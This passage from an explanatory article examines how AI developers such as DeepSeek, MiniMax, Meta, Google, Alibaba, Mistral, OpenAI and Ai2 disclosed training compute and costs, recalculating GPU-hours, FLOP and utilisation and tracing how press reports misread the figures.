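In the paragraph that gives the total, DeepSeek says the figure covers only the "official training" of V3 and excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation experiment removes or changes one component to see what difference it makes.) The figure also omits salaries and the cost of acquiring data, since it is only hours multiplied by a price.

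An outsider can roughly estimate the compute used by one of the excluded experiments. To check that training in an 8-bit number format worked, DeepSeek tried it on two smaller models for about a trillion tokens and compared the results with 16-bit training. The larger model was about the size of DeepSeek-V2. At the rate DeepSeek published for V2, the 16-bit run at that size would have taken about 170,000 GPU-hours, or 6% of V3's total.

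The small post-training figure also leaves out some compute. DeepSeek taught V3 to reason partly by distillation from a model in its R1 series, and the table has no line for the compute used to train that model.

### Comparing the hours with the operations

DeepSeek did not publish a FLOP total, but the first formula gives one for pre-training:

6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The utilisation this implies depends on the peak speed assumed for the H800. DeepSeek ran most of the heavy calculations in an 8-bit format but kept attention and some other parts in higher-precision formats, so no single peak applies to the whole run.

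| Assumed peak (FLOP per second) | Basis | Implied utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 9.89 × 10^14 | 16-bit format | 35% |
| 1.513 × 10^15 | 8-bit format, as Denain and Wu assumed | 23% |
| 1.98 × 10^15 | Twice the 16-bit peak, the gain that DeepSeek says is theoretically possible | 17% |

Epoch AI also estimated utilisation at about 23%, for a run of 55 days. DeepSeek-V2's implied utilisation was 20%, so none of these results is surprising for a mixture-of-experts model, and the hours and tokens are consistent with each other. As with V2, the GPU-hours alone would have given a less accurate estimate of training compute. At 40% utilisation, they give 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP with the 16-bit peak and 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP with the peak in the second row. The latter estimate is 77% too high.

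The table also lets outsiders measure how much DeepSeek's engineering improved between V2 and V3. V3 has 76% more active parameters and so needs 76% more FLOP per token, yet training it on a trillion tokens took only 4% more GPU-hours (180,000, against 172,800 for V2). DeepSeek attributes the improvement to the 8-bit format and a schedule in which the chips exchange data while they compute.

### How people read the figure in January 2025

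The first readers quoted the table accurately. In December, Willison gave both the GPU-hours and the dollar figure, called the latter an estimated cost, and concluded that a model of that class could now be trained for less than $6 million. He compared the GPU-hours with the 30.84 million used for Llama 3.1 405B, about eleven times as many. The ratio is similar in FLOP (11.5), so differences in chips and number formats do not distort the comparison. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* called V3 "extremely good" for the number of FLOP used.

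In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3's base model, and published a paper on it that gave no training cost. But McKenna (2025) reported in *Everyone is freaking out about Chinese AI startup DeepSeek* that DeepSeek said it had made R1 in two months for under $6 million, or 3% to 5% of what OpenAI's comparable model, o1, had reportedly cost. The two months and the $6 million match the V3 report, which lists just under two months for pre-training and a total training cost of $5.576 million.

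The figure was now attached to R1 and presented as the cost of making a model, which a reader would take to include the research behind it. The comparison with o1 then set the cost of renting hardware for DeepSeek's final training run against a reported cost of creating OpenAI's model.

McKenna's article appeared on 27 January, the day technology shares fell. Nvidia lost nearly 17%, or more than $589 billion of market value, according to *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap* (Tom's Hardware). Arm, Broadcom and Oracle each fell by more than 10%, and the Nasdaq index fell by 3.1%. Nusca (2025) described Nvidia's loss as the largest one-day loss by any company in US history.

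The cost table alone cannot explain the timing, because it had been public for a month. R1's abilities and its price to users were new. Gavin Baker, an investor whom McKenna quoted, thought R1's low running cost mattered more than the $6 million. By his figures, using R1 cost 93% less than using o1.

Baker also made the soundest objection to how people were using the number. He correctly pointed to the exclusions stated in DeepSeek's own report, and argued that a $6 million run was possible only for a laboratory that had already spent "hundreds of millions of dollars" on research. That amount was his own estimate. If DeepSeek's final runs made up the same share of research compute spending as Denain and Wu later found at MiniMax and Z.ai (22.6% and 12.3%), $5.576 million would imply total research compute spending of about $25 million to $45 million. This range is only a rough guide, since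 DeepSeek may have divided its spending differently and salaries are not included.

*How DeepSeek Did It* lists similar objections from sceptics, who noted that the $5.6 million figure omits salaries, data acquisition and labelling, failed runs and other research. They were right that this is not the full cost of developing V3, but DeepSeek had not said it was.

Doubts about the compute figure were weaker. Some people thought 3 × 10^24 FLOP was too little for a model this good, since Llama 3 70B had used about twice as much and scored well below it. Epoch AI replied that V3 would be expected to need less compute because it has architectural improvements that Llama 3 lacks. Other sceptics claimed that DeepSeek secretly owned better chips. Even if it did, that would not contradict its report that this training run used 2,048 chips.

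Both people and AI systems have continued to misreport the table. *DeepResearchEval* (2026), a paper on testing AI research assistants, includes the statement that V3 took "2,788M" GPU-hours, which is a thousand times too many. A human annotator had marked the statement correct. An AI fact-checker caught the error but wrongly claimed that the $5.6 million was a "community-derived estimate" that DeepSeek's paper did not report. The final judge upheld the fact-checker's verdict without correcting that claim.

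### The cost of R1

DeepSeek published a training cost for R1 in September 2025, in the supplementary material to a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper in *Nature*. Like the V3 table, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists H800 GPU-hours by stage and uses an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour. DeepSeek spent 101,000 GPU-hours on R1-Zero, an earlier model trained by reinforcement learning without worked examples, 5,000 on creating fine-tuning data, and 41,000 on R1 itself. The total is 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000.

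The supplementary material also gives the chips and the duration. R1-Zero ran on 512 H800s for about 198 hours and R1 on the same number for about 80, which reproduces the hours in the table. (DeepSeek also describes R1's run as "about 4 days", but four full days would be 96 hours.)

The table does not include V3's base model, from which both R1-Zero and R1 started. Adding the relevant lines from the two tables gives the compute for the whole path to R1:

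| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 per hour | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million | December 2024 |
| V3 context extension | 119,000 | $0.238 million | December 2024 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $0.202 million | September 2025 |
| Fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $0.010 million | September 2025 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $0.082 million | September 2025 |
| Total | 2,930,000 | $5.860 million | |

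The "under $6 million" figure reported in January was therefore about right for R1's final training, although journalists had taken it from another model's table. It was not the full cost of making R1. For example, DeepSeek mentions that it first experimented on A100s with a 30-billion-parameter model, but gives no hours for that work.

Publication also corrected an estimate by Epoch AI, which had put the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero at about a fifth of the compute for pre-training. DeepSeek's figures put it at 3.8% of the GPU-hours used for pre-training. The share of FLOP could differ if the chips ran at different efficiencies in the two stages, but that is unlikely to account for a fivefold gap.

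Some of the press made the opposite of January's mistake, quoting a figure too small for what they said it covered. A Reuters report carried by CTV News gave $294,000 as the cost of training R1 and compared it with the "much more" than $100 million that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had mentioned for "foundational model training". DeepSeek's equivalent was the training of V3, which the article left out. The article also reported that R1 had trained for 80 hours in total on 512 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to about $82,000 rather than $294,000, because the 80 hours cover only the last stage.

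Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, reprinted from *Nature*'s news pages, explained that the $294,000 came on top of about $6 million for the base model, but its subheading gave the cost of making the model as $300,000. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* noted in its text, but not in its headline, that the figure left out the base model. A table that lists only the newest stage makes it easy to mistake that stage's cost for the total, and DeepSeek could have prevented much of this confusion by adding a line for V3, the base model.

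### DeepSeek-V3.2 gives a ratio

DeepSeek did not repeat the table for V3.2, which it released in December 2025. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) gives no GPU-hours, chip count or dollar cost for training. The $2 rental price appears again, but only in an estimate of what the model costs to run.

DeepSeek states that V3.2's post-training compute budget exceeded 10% of the pre-training cost. This is partial disclosure, because an outsider can convert it to hours only by assuming that "pre-training cost" means V3's 2.664 million GPU-hours. Post-training would then have taken more than 266,000 GPU-hours, worth at least $533,000 at the old price. The same ratio was 0.2% for V3, by its own table, and 5.5% for R1 if all 147,000 hours count. DeepSeek evidently shifted a good deal of compute into post-training.

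It is not entirely clear what the 10% covers. DeepSeek applies it to post-training as a whole in one place and to the reinforcement learning budget in another. The difference could be large, because DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for mathematics, programming and other fields, each with a lot of reinforcement learning, and used them to generate data for the final model. It does not say whether the budget includes the specialist models' compute.

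V3.2 also had additional pre-training, and DeepSeek gives enough detail to calculate the compute. DeepSeek trained V3.1-Terminus, an updated version of V3, on 943.7 billion tokens to adapt it to a form of attention that needs less compute. If the model still had 37 billion active parameters, the first formula gives 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP, about 6% of V3's pre-training compute. The true figure is probably higher, because the training sequences were 128,000 tokens long and attention accounts for more of the compute at that length.

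DeepSeek acknowledged that V3.2 had less world knowledge than the leading proprietary models and attributed the gap to "fewer total training FLOPs". It planned to increase pre-training compute in later models. It didn't state the total for V3.2, so readers couldn't tell how much less compute it had used.

### MiniMax-M1 and the cost of one stage

MiniMax published a training cost in a similar form in June 2025, three months before DeepSeek did so for R1. In the abstract of *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the company states that the "full RL training" of its reasoning model took three weeks on 512 H800s, at a rental cost of "just $534,700". The dollar figure also served as advertising there, whereas DeepSeek had given V3's GPU-hours in its abstract and left the dollar cost for the introduction.

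Three weeks on 512 chips is 258,048 GPU-hours, so the sum works out to about $2.07 per GPU-hour. These figures directly disclose the compute for the reinforcement learning stage, which took about 1.8 times as many H800-hours as all of the work in DeepSeek's R1 table.

The reinforcement learning stage in the headline was a small part of the model's training. MiniMax started with its earlier model MiniMax-Text-01, which has 45.9 billion active parameters, and continued its pre-training on another 7.5 trillion tokens before the reinforcement learning. By the first formula, that continued pre-training took 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. On H800s in a 16-bit format, at 30–50% utilisation, it would have needed 1.2 million to 1.9 million GPU-hours, 4.5 to 7.5 times as many as the reinforcement learning. These figures exclude the original pre-training of MiniMax-Text-01.

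A careful reader of the abstract would see that the cost covers only reinforcement learning. But MiniMax later writes that "the complete training cycle" took three weeks on 512 GPUs, and quoting that sentence out of context would make M1 look several times cheaper than it was. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes those 258,048 GPU-hours in a comparison of reported training effort, written for governments deciding whether to train their own models. A government that used that number to budget for a model like M1 would cover only the last stage of training and would still need a base model.

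## 2025: Llama 4, Gemma 3, Qwen3, Mistral and gpt-oss

An outsider can estimate an open-weight model's training compute from its token count or its accelerator-hours. In 2025, most of the main developers published only one of the two. Meta published both, Google and Alibaba published token counts, and OpenAI published accelerator-hours. Mistral published neither for its largest model, only the number of chips.

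| Model | Release | Tokens | Hardware figures | Form | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | March | 14 trillion | 6,144 TPUv5p, no duration | Indirect, partial | 2.3 × 10^24 |
| Llama 4 Scout | April | 40 trillion | 5.0 million H100-hours | Direct | 4.1 × 10^24 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April | 22 trillion | 2.38 million H100-hours | Direct | 2.2 × 10^24 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | April | 36 trillion | None | Indirect | 4.8 × 10^24 |
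| gpt-oss-120b | August | "Trillions" | 2.1 million H100-hours | Direct | 2.2–3.0 × 10^24 at 30–40% utilisation |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | September | 15 trillion | Ratios to two earlier models | Indirect, partial | 2.7 × 10^23 |
| Mistral Large 3 | December | Not stated | 3,000 H200s, no duration | Partial | Unknown |

The FLOP column uses the first formula except for gpt-oss-120b, where the estimate comes from the hours.

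### Llama 4

Meta's two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, were its first with a mixture-of-experts design. Each has 17 billion active parameters, out of a total of 109 billion in Scout and 400 billion in Maverick. Meta published an announcement and a model card but no technical report, and the European Open Source AI Index found no preprint or peer-reviewed paper. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) is an independent survey of public material, though its title echoes that of Meta's Llama 3 paper and could easily be mistaken for that of an official report.

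The model card, which Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* reproduces, gives GPU-hours and approximate token counts for both models. From these an outsider can calculate utilisation, here as a share of the H100's 16-bit peak:

| Model | Tokens | H100-hours | FLOP (first formula) | Implied utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scout | 40 trillion | 5.0 million | 4.1 × 10^24 | 23% |
| Maverick | 22 trillion | 2.38 million | 2.2 × 10^24 | 26% |

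These shares are close to those for DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts models. An outsider who had only the hours and assumed a 40% share would have overestimated Scout's compute by 75% and Maverick's by 51%. The card is clearer than its predecessor about what the hours cover. Meta labelled them "training" for Llama 3.1 but specifies pre-training for Llama 4, in text that also appears in NVIDIA's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*.

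Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, so readers lost most of the information that had made Llama 3.1 405B easy to check. Meta gave no FLOP total for Scout or Maverick, no measured training speed and no record of interruptions. Stanford CRFM, a research centre that scores developers' openness, notes in its *Meta Transparency Report* that Meta also left out the number of chips and the length of the runs.

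Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), describes an overall data mixture of "more than 30 trillion tokens" but gives no separate count for Scout or Maverick. An estimate based on the announcement alone, using 30 trillion tokens for both models, would put Scout's compute 25% too low and Maverick's 36% too high.

The announcement gives a training speed only for Behemoth, which was still in training and had not been released. Behemoth had 288 billion active parameters and served as a teacher for Maverick. Meta reported that it trained Behemoth in an 8-bit format on 32,000 GPUs, at 390 trillion FLOP per second per GPU. If those were H100s, that is 20% of their 8-bit peak. Despite the 8-bit format, it is also slightly slower than the 400 trillion Meta had measured for the dense Llama 3.1 405B in a 16-bit format on half as many GPUs.

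If Behemoth had trained on 30 trillion tokens, it would have used 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, about 23 times as much as Maverick. Meta distilled Maverick from Behemoth while Behemoth was still in pre-training, so most of Behemoth's predictions required no extra compute. Meta had to run Behemoth separately on data that only Maverick saw. Processing a token with Behemoth takes 2 × 288 billion FLOP, 5.6 times the compute needed to train Maverick on that token. If a tenth of Maverick's tokens needed this, running Behemoth would have added 56% to Maverick's total compute.

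Meta does not say whether the 2.38 million hours include these passes. The total probably includes few of them, since Maverick has the same number of active parameters as Scout but took fewer hours per trillion tokens (108,000 against 125,000).

### Gemma 3

Google kept to its earlier practice for Gemma 3, which came in four sizes. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists the type and number of chips for each model and, in a separate passage, the number of tokens. It doesn't give the length of any run. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) lists 16-bit peaks of 2.75 × 10^14 FLOP per second for the TPUv4 and 4.59 × 10^14 for the TPUv5p, so an outsider can estimate the missing durations:

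| Model | Tokens | Chips | FLOP (first formula) | Duration at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 2 trillion | 512 TPUv5e | 1.2 × 10^22 | 3 days |
| 4B | 4 trillion | 2,048 TPUv5e | 9.3 × 10^22 | 7 days |
| 12B | 12 trillion | 6,144 TPUv4 | 8.5 × 10^23 | 15 days |
| 27B | 14 trillion | 6,144 TPUv5p | 2.3 × 10^24 | 23 days |

The FLOP figures leave out the teacher's computation, this time for every model size, because Google used distillation to train the largest model too. The report's account of pre-training does not name the teacher or give its size. A teacher three times as large as the student would double the computation, raising the total for the 27B model from 2.3 × 10^24 to 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

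Gemma 3 also accepts images, and its token counts include them. Google DeepMind ran the images through a separate, frozen vision model beforehand and trained the language models on the stored results. It says this added no compute to the training of the language models. That is true of the runs themselves, but processing the images still took compute that the formula leaves out. The vision model has only 417 million parameters, so its compute probably matters much less than the teacher's.

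### Qwen3 and Qwen3-Next

Alibaba disclosed Qwen3's token counts more clearly than Qwen2.5's, which it gave as "up to 18 trillion". The Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) says that all Qwen3 models trained on 36 trillion tokens in three stages: over 30 trillion tokens of general text, about 5 trillion with more science, code and reasoning, and hundreds of billions from long documents.

The largest model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, has 235 billion parameters but only 22 billion are active, so its pre-training took about 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The smaller, dense 32B model took about 45% more, 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP. The eight models together took about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

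Alibaba gave no chip type, chip count or GPU-hours for Qwen3's pre-training. For post-training, it reported that distilling a small model from a large one took about a tenth of the GPU-hours needed for the full series of training stages. So the company measures GPU-hours and will publish a comparison when it supports a claim about efficiency.

The totals above also exclude the compute used to make the data. The Qwen team used earlier Qwen2.5 models to write trillions of tokens of textbooks, questions and code, and other models to extract text from PDF files. The team does not say which sizes of Qwen2.5 wrote the tokens. If the 72B model wrote 1 trillion tokens, it used at least 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, or 3% of the flagship's pre-training compute. Writing several trillion tokens would have used more than 10%.

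Alibaba published two ratios for Qwen3-Next, an 80-billion-parameter model released in September, along with figures that indirectly disclose its training compute. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3-Next*, the model has about 3 billion active parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens from the Qwen3 dataset. Qwen's model card repeats those figures, which give 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP.

The ratios add information about efficiency. Alibaba reports that Qwen3-Next needed less than 80% of the GPU-hours of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with the same number of active parameters, and 9.3% of the "compute cost" of Qwen3-32B. Elsewhere in the post it equates training cost with GPU-hours. The first formula gives different ratios:

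| Compared with | Qwen3-Next's share of GPU-hours (published) | Its share of FLOP (first formula) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Under 80% | 42% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9.3% | 3.9% |

If Alibaba used the same chips for both models, training Qwen3-Next performed only about 42% as many operations per GPU-hour as training Qwen3-32B. If Qwen3-32B ran at 40% utilisation, Qwen3-Next ran at about 17%. DeepSeek-V2 showed the same pattern. The saving Alibaba advertised was therefore smaller than the parameter and token counts alone suggest, and presumably closer to the saving in money.

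Alibaba never published the GPU-hours for either of the older models, so ratios such as 9.3% cannot be converted into GPU-hours.

### Mistral Large 2 and Mistral Large 3

In July 2025, Mistral published environmental figures for Mistral Large 2, its 2024 model. The consultancy Carbone 4 carried out the study with ADEME, the French agency for ecological transition, and two other consultancies reviewed it. Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) reports 20,400 tonnes of CO2-equivalent, 281,000 cubic metres of water and a measure of the metals and minerals consumed. It omits total FLOPs, GPU-hours and electricity use.

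Nobody can calculate training compute from those emissions. Mistral introduces them as the footprint of training, but they also include server manufacturing and, according to Mistral, 18 months of use. That period is puzzling because Mistral released the model only in July 2024 and the count stops in January 2025. Carbone 4's *A New Milestone for Environmental Transparency in Generative AI* identifies electricity for training and use as the main source of emissions and hardware as a significant one, but it doesn't separate training from use.

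Converting emissions into training compute could give badly wrong results, as figures from Llama 4's model card show. Meta's emissions estimate works out at 0.27 kg of CO2-equivalent per H100-hour. At that rate, Mistral's 20,400 tonnes would be 75 million H100-hours, ten times the total for Scout and Maverick. *French AI startup discloses full lifecycle consumption and emissions* gives the size of Mistral Large 2 as 123 billion parameters. At 40% utilisation, 75 million H100-hours would be enough to train a model of that size on about 145 trillion tokens, which is not credible for a 2024 model.

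Mistral published one figure that could help separate use from training. It estimated that a 400-token response from its assistant emits 1.14 grams of CO2-equivalent, so a billion such responses would account for 1,140 tonnes, or 6% of the total. An outsider who knew how many responses the model had produced could subtract their share, but Mistral did not publish that number, even though it argued in the same article that developers could be required to report the impact of training separately.

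A parameter count and a plausible dataset size give a better estimate of Mistral Large 2's training compute than the environmental study does. If the model trained on 7 trillion to 18 trillion tokens, the range for Alibaba's 72B models of 2024, its training took 5.2 × 10^24 to 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

Mistral gave a chip count but no emissions information for Mistral Large 3, released in December. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) states that the company trained the model "from scratch on 3000 of NVIDIA's H200 GPUs". Dell's copy of the model card, *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, gives the same number. For the three smaller models released alongside Large 3, Mistral named only the chip generation, NVIDIA's Hopper.

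This was still more than Mistral had published about training Mistral 7B or Mixtral. Mistral Large 3 has 41 billion active parameters out of 675 billion, but Mistral did not disclose the token count or how many days training took. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, and 3,000 of them could have performed anywhere from 7 × 10^23 FLOP, in two weeks at 20% utilisation, to 9 × 10^24 FLOP, in three months at 40%, a thirteenfold range.

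Guessing the number of training tokens narrows the estimate of Mistral Large 3's training compute more than knowing the chips does. DeepSeek trained V3, a model of almost the same size, on 14.8 trillion tokens. With that many tokens, Mistral Large 3 would have used 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. With Qwen3's 36 trillion, it would have used 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

The announcement also directs customers to technical documentation on a separate "AI Governance Hub", but does not list what the documentation contains. Mistral may give customers details it leaves out of its public announcements.

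### gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. It published more about their compute than it had about GPT-4's. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training the larger model took 2.1 million H100-hours and that the smaller one needed "almost 10x fewer". The card lists each model's parameters by component and reports 5.1 billion active parameters for the larger one, but it gives the dataset's size only as "trillions of tokens".

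This is the reverse of what Alibaba did for Qwen3. Outsiders have to estimate the FLOP from the hours and then, if they want the size of the dataset, divide by the parameters:

2.1 × 10^6 hours × 3,600 seconds × 9.89 × 10^14 = 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP at the 16-bit peak

30–40% utilisation: 2.2–3.0 × 10^24 FLOP

2.2–3.0 × 10^24 ÷ (6 × 5.1 × 10^9) = 73–98 trillion tokens

That would be two to almost three times as many tokens as Alibaba used for Qwen3. It need not mean that OpenAI had that much distinct text, because the formula counts repeated data each time. But the result rests on three assumptions: that the chips did 16-bit arithmetic, that they reached 30–40% utilisation, and that all the hours went into pre-training. Changing them one at a time gives:

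| Assumption changed | Pre-training FLOP | Implied tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2–3.0 × 10^24 | 73–98 trillion |
| 8-bit arithmetic at 30–40% of the 8-bit peak | 4.5–6.0 × 10^24 | 147–195 trillion |
| 8-bit arithmetic at the speed Meta reported for Behemoth | 2.9 × 10^24 | 96 trillion |
| 16-bit arithmetic at 20% utilisation | 1.5 × 10^24 | 49 trillion |
| A fifth of the hours spent on reinforcement learning | 1.8–2.4 × 10^24 | 59–78 trillion |
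| Half of the hours spent on reinforcement learning | 1.1–1.5 × 10^24 | 37–49 trillion |

OpenAI does not state the number format it used in pre-training. During post-training it stored most of the weights in a format of about 4 bits, which saves memory but does not show which format pre-training used. In theory, 8-bit arithmetic would double the estimate, but measured speeds make that unlikely. Behemoth ran at 20% of peak 8-bit speed, and DeepSeek-V3's GPU hours and token count imply 17%. At Behemoth's speed, the estimate falls within the original range.

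The card does not make clear whether its 2.1 million hours include reinforcement learning. It gives the figure under the heading "Pretraining", which suggests that the hours cover only that stage, but the wording is "the training run", which could mean all of it. The difference could matter, because OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* mentions a "high-compute RL stage" in post-training, though OpenAI does not quantify "high-compute". DeepSeek's published work on R1 took 5.5% as many hours as V3's pre-training, so a share of half would be far above anything DeepSeek reported for that model. The heading is the better guide, and if the hours do exclude reinforcement learning, the model's whole training took more than 2.1 million.

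Utilisation is the weakest of the three assumptions. The 30–40% range suits large dense models, but gpt-oss-120b uses 4 of the 128 experts in each block for any token, and about 4% of its parameters overall. Scout and Maverick ran at 23% and 26% of the 16-bit peak, and Qwen3-Next, which is about as sparse as gpt-oss-120b, probably ran lower. At 15% utilisation, the 2.1 million hours would correspond to about 37 trillion tokens, close to the size of Qwen3's dataset. The hours therefore do not show that OpenAI used an unusually large amount of data.

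The smaller model's training hours are another reason for caution. It has 3.6 billion active parameters, so on the same data and at the same efficiency it would have needed about 70% of the larger model's hours, or 1.5 million. It needed only a little over 210,000, which corresponds to about 10 trillion to 14 trillion tokens at 30–40% utilisation. Either OpenAI trained the smaller model on roughly a seventh as many tokens, or the larger model's hours include work that the smaller one did not require. A token count for each model would show which explanation is right.

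For Qwen3, the uncertain figure is GPU-hours. Its 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP would take 3.3 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation and 6.7 million at 20%, but Alibaba has not said that it used H100s. Qwen3-235B-A22B took more pre-training compute than gpt-oss-120b under every assumption in the table except the second, but nobody outside the two companies can tell which of them used its chips more efficiently.

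## Fully open projects, IBM and NVIDIA

Two early academic projects reported the compute they used for research as well as for final training runs. BigScience, an international research workshop, trained the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. *BLOOM* (2022) puts the electricity for training at 433 MWh and the emissions at 25 tonnes of CO2-equivalent. It also estimates that the final run caused about 37% of the emissions from all the workshop's computing, and that intermediate runs and evaluation caused the rest. The Pythia team also reported research compute and final training compute separately, in GPU-hours.

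Among the developers of later fully open projects, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, and the Swiss AI Initiative, a publicly funded consortium, disclosed their training compute directly. LLM360, a project based largely at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, left readers to calculate it.

| Model | Tokens | Hardware figures | Form | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
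| K2 65B | 1.5 trillion | 480 A100s | Indirect, partial | 5.7 × 10^23 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 6.6 trillion | Two named H100 clusters | Direct | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| Apertus 70B | 15 trillion | About 6 million GH200-hours | Direct | 6.74 × 10^24 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 5.8 trillion | 1,024 H100s, about 56 days | Direct | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| K2-V2 70B | 15 trillion | H200s, number not stated | Indirect, partial | 6.3 × 10^24 |

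The FLOP figures for OLMo 2 and Apertus come from their developers. The others use the first formula.

### OLMo 2

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) lists 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP for Ai2's 7B model, 4.6 × 10^23 for the 13B and 1.3 × 10^24 for the 32B. These totals come from multiplying parameters by tokens, so, like Falcon's, they give little information beyond the token counts. The token counts are thorough. Ai2 finished the 32B model by averaging the results of four separate runs on selected data, and the model's count includes the tokens from all four.

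Ai2's main argument was that OLMo 2 matched models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 with less compute, so it needed FLOP totals for other developers' models as well as its own. In the OLMo 2 paper, Walsh and colleagues left the entries for Mistral's models blank because Mistral had not published token counts, and noted that Qwen2.5's developers had declined to give an exact count for each size. They also listed Qwen2.5-32B at 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP in the table of base models, which is the figure for the 14B model. The table of chat models gives 3.5 × 10^24 for the 32B model, which matches the formula's result for 18 trillion tokens.

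Ai2 also named its suppliers. It trained most of the 7B model on Jupiter, a cluster of 1,024 H100s in Texas operated by Cirrascale Cloud Services, and most of the 13B on Augusta, a cluster of 160 eight-GPU servers that Google Cloud provides in Iowa. Other Ai2 projects shared these clusters, so the cluster sizes do not show how many chips each run used.

Energy use gives a rough estimate of GPU-hours. Ai2 measured a server's power draw every 25 milliseconds and calculated energy use of 131 MWh for the 7B model and 257 MWh for the 13B. If each GPU drew its full 700 watts, that is 187,000 and 367,000 GPU-hours, which implies utilisation of 27% and 35%. The estimated hours would be higher if the GPUs drew less power, and lower if the measurement included the rest of the server.

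The same table lists 1,022 MWh for Llama 3.1 8B, nearly eight times as much as for OLMo 2 7B, though Llama needed only four times the FLOP. Meta's figure is its GPU-hours multiplied by 700 watts, so it reflects the unusually high number of hours Meta reported for that model.

Emissions are a much poorer guide to compute than energy is. Training the two smaller OLMo 2 models took about 391 MWh, slightly less than BLOOM, but emitted 154 tonnes of CO2-equivalent, six times as much, because the local grids burn more fossil fuel. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) shows how far an outside estimate can miss for this reason. It arrived at 220 tonnes for BLOOM, against a reference range of 50–80 tonnes, after making the wrong assumptions about where the model was trained and on what electricity. (The reference range presumably covers more than the 25 tonnes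 for training electricity.)

### Olmo 3

Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, thought that a single dollar figure, such as DeepSeek-V3's $5.576 million, gave a poor picture of the resources a model takes. They reported elapsed time instead. About 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of Olmo 3 Think 32B, a reasoning model, on a cluster of 1,024 H100s reserved for the project. Their account of costs has no FLOP total and does not name the cluster's operator, but it does give the chips and time for each stage:

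| Stage | Chips and time | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 5.5 trillion tokens | 512 H100s for 9.5 days, then 1,024 for 35 days | 977,000 |
| Mid-training on selected data | Two runs on 512 H100s each, about 1.5 days | 37,000 |
| Training on long documents | 1,024 H100s, about 1 day | 25,000 |
| Post-training | About 9 days, number of chips varied | Up to 221,000 |

Multiplying the times by the chip counts gives a total of at most 1.26 million GPU-hours. Ai2's cost estimate of $2.75 million is based on 1.38 million, because Ai2 priced the whole cluster for all 56 days at $2 per GPU-hour, although pre-training used only half the cluster for the first nine and a half days.

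Because Ai2 published both the elapsed time and the training speed, readers can calculate how much time the run lost. The 32B model trained at 1,960 tokens per second per GPU, which Ettinger and colleagues report as 41% utilisation. At that speed, 5.5 trillion tokens would take 779,000 GPU-hours. The run took 977,000, or 25% more, and its overall utilisation was about 30%. Ettinger and colleagues say their durations include restarts after crashes and other engineering problems. The hours published for the first Llama and for DeepSeek-V3 probably exclude such losses.

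The paper gives a speed of 7,700 tokens per second per GPU for the 7B model. At that speed, pre-training on 5.93 trillion tokens would take 214,000 GPU-hours without interruptions, or about 268,000 if the run lost as much time as the 32B run did.

The 56 days cover more than the final training run. In post-training, Ai2 ran each stage several times to find good settings. For supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from worked examples, it tried four learning rates at once, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. The four runs used about 37,000 GPU-hours in total, including about 9,000 for the version Ai2 kept. Ai2 also lost at least a day of reinforcement learning to unstable runs. Post-training took 16% of the elapsed time, whereas in DeepSeek-V3's table it accounts for 0.2% of the GPU-hours. Some of that difference comes from how much of its work each developer counted.

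The period does not cover the research behind the recipe, which Ai2 did on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. In the OLMo 2 paper, Ai2 had promised a fuller account of the footprint of development. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* cites the resulting study, by Morrison and colleagues, as finding that runs other than the final one can make up at least half of a model's training footprint.

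The $2.75 million estimate also leaves out the last training stage of Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, which Ai2 presents as its flagship model. After the first release, Ai2 extended its best reinforcement learning run by three weeks on 224 GPUs to produce this model. The extension added about 113,000 GPU-hours, or $226,000 at the same price per GPU-hour. Quoting $2.75 million as the cost of Olmo 3.1 would repeat, on a smaller scale, the mistake of quoting DeepSeek V3's training cost as R1's.

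### Apertus

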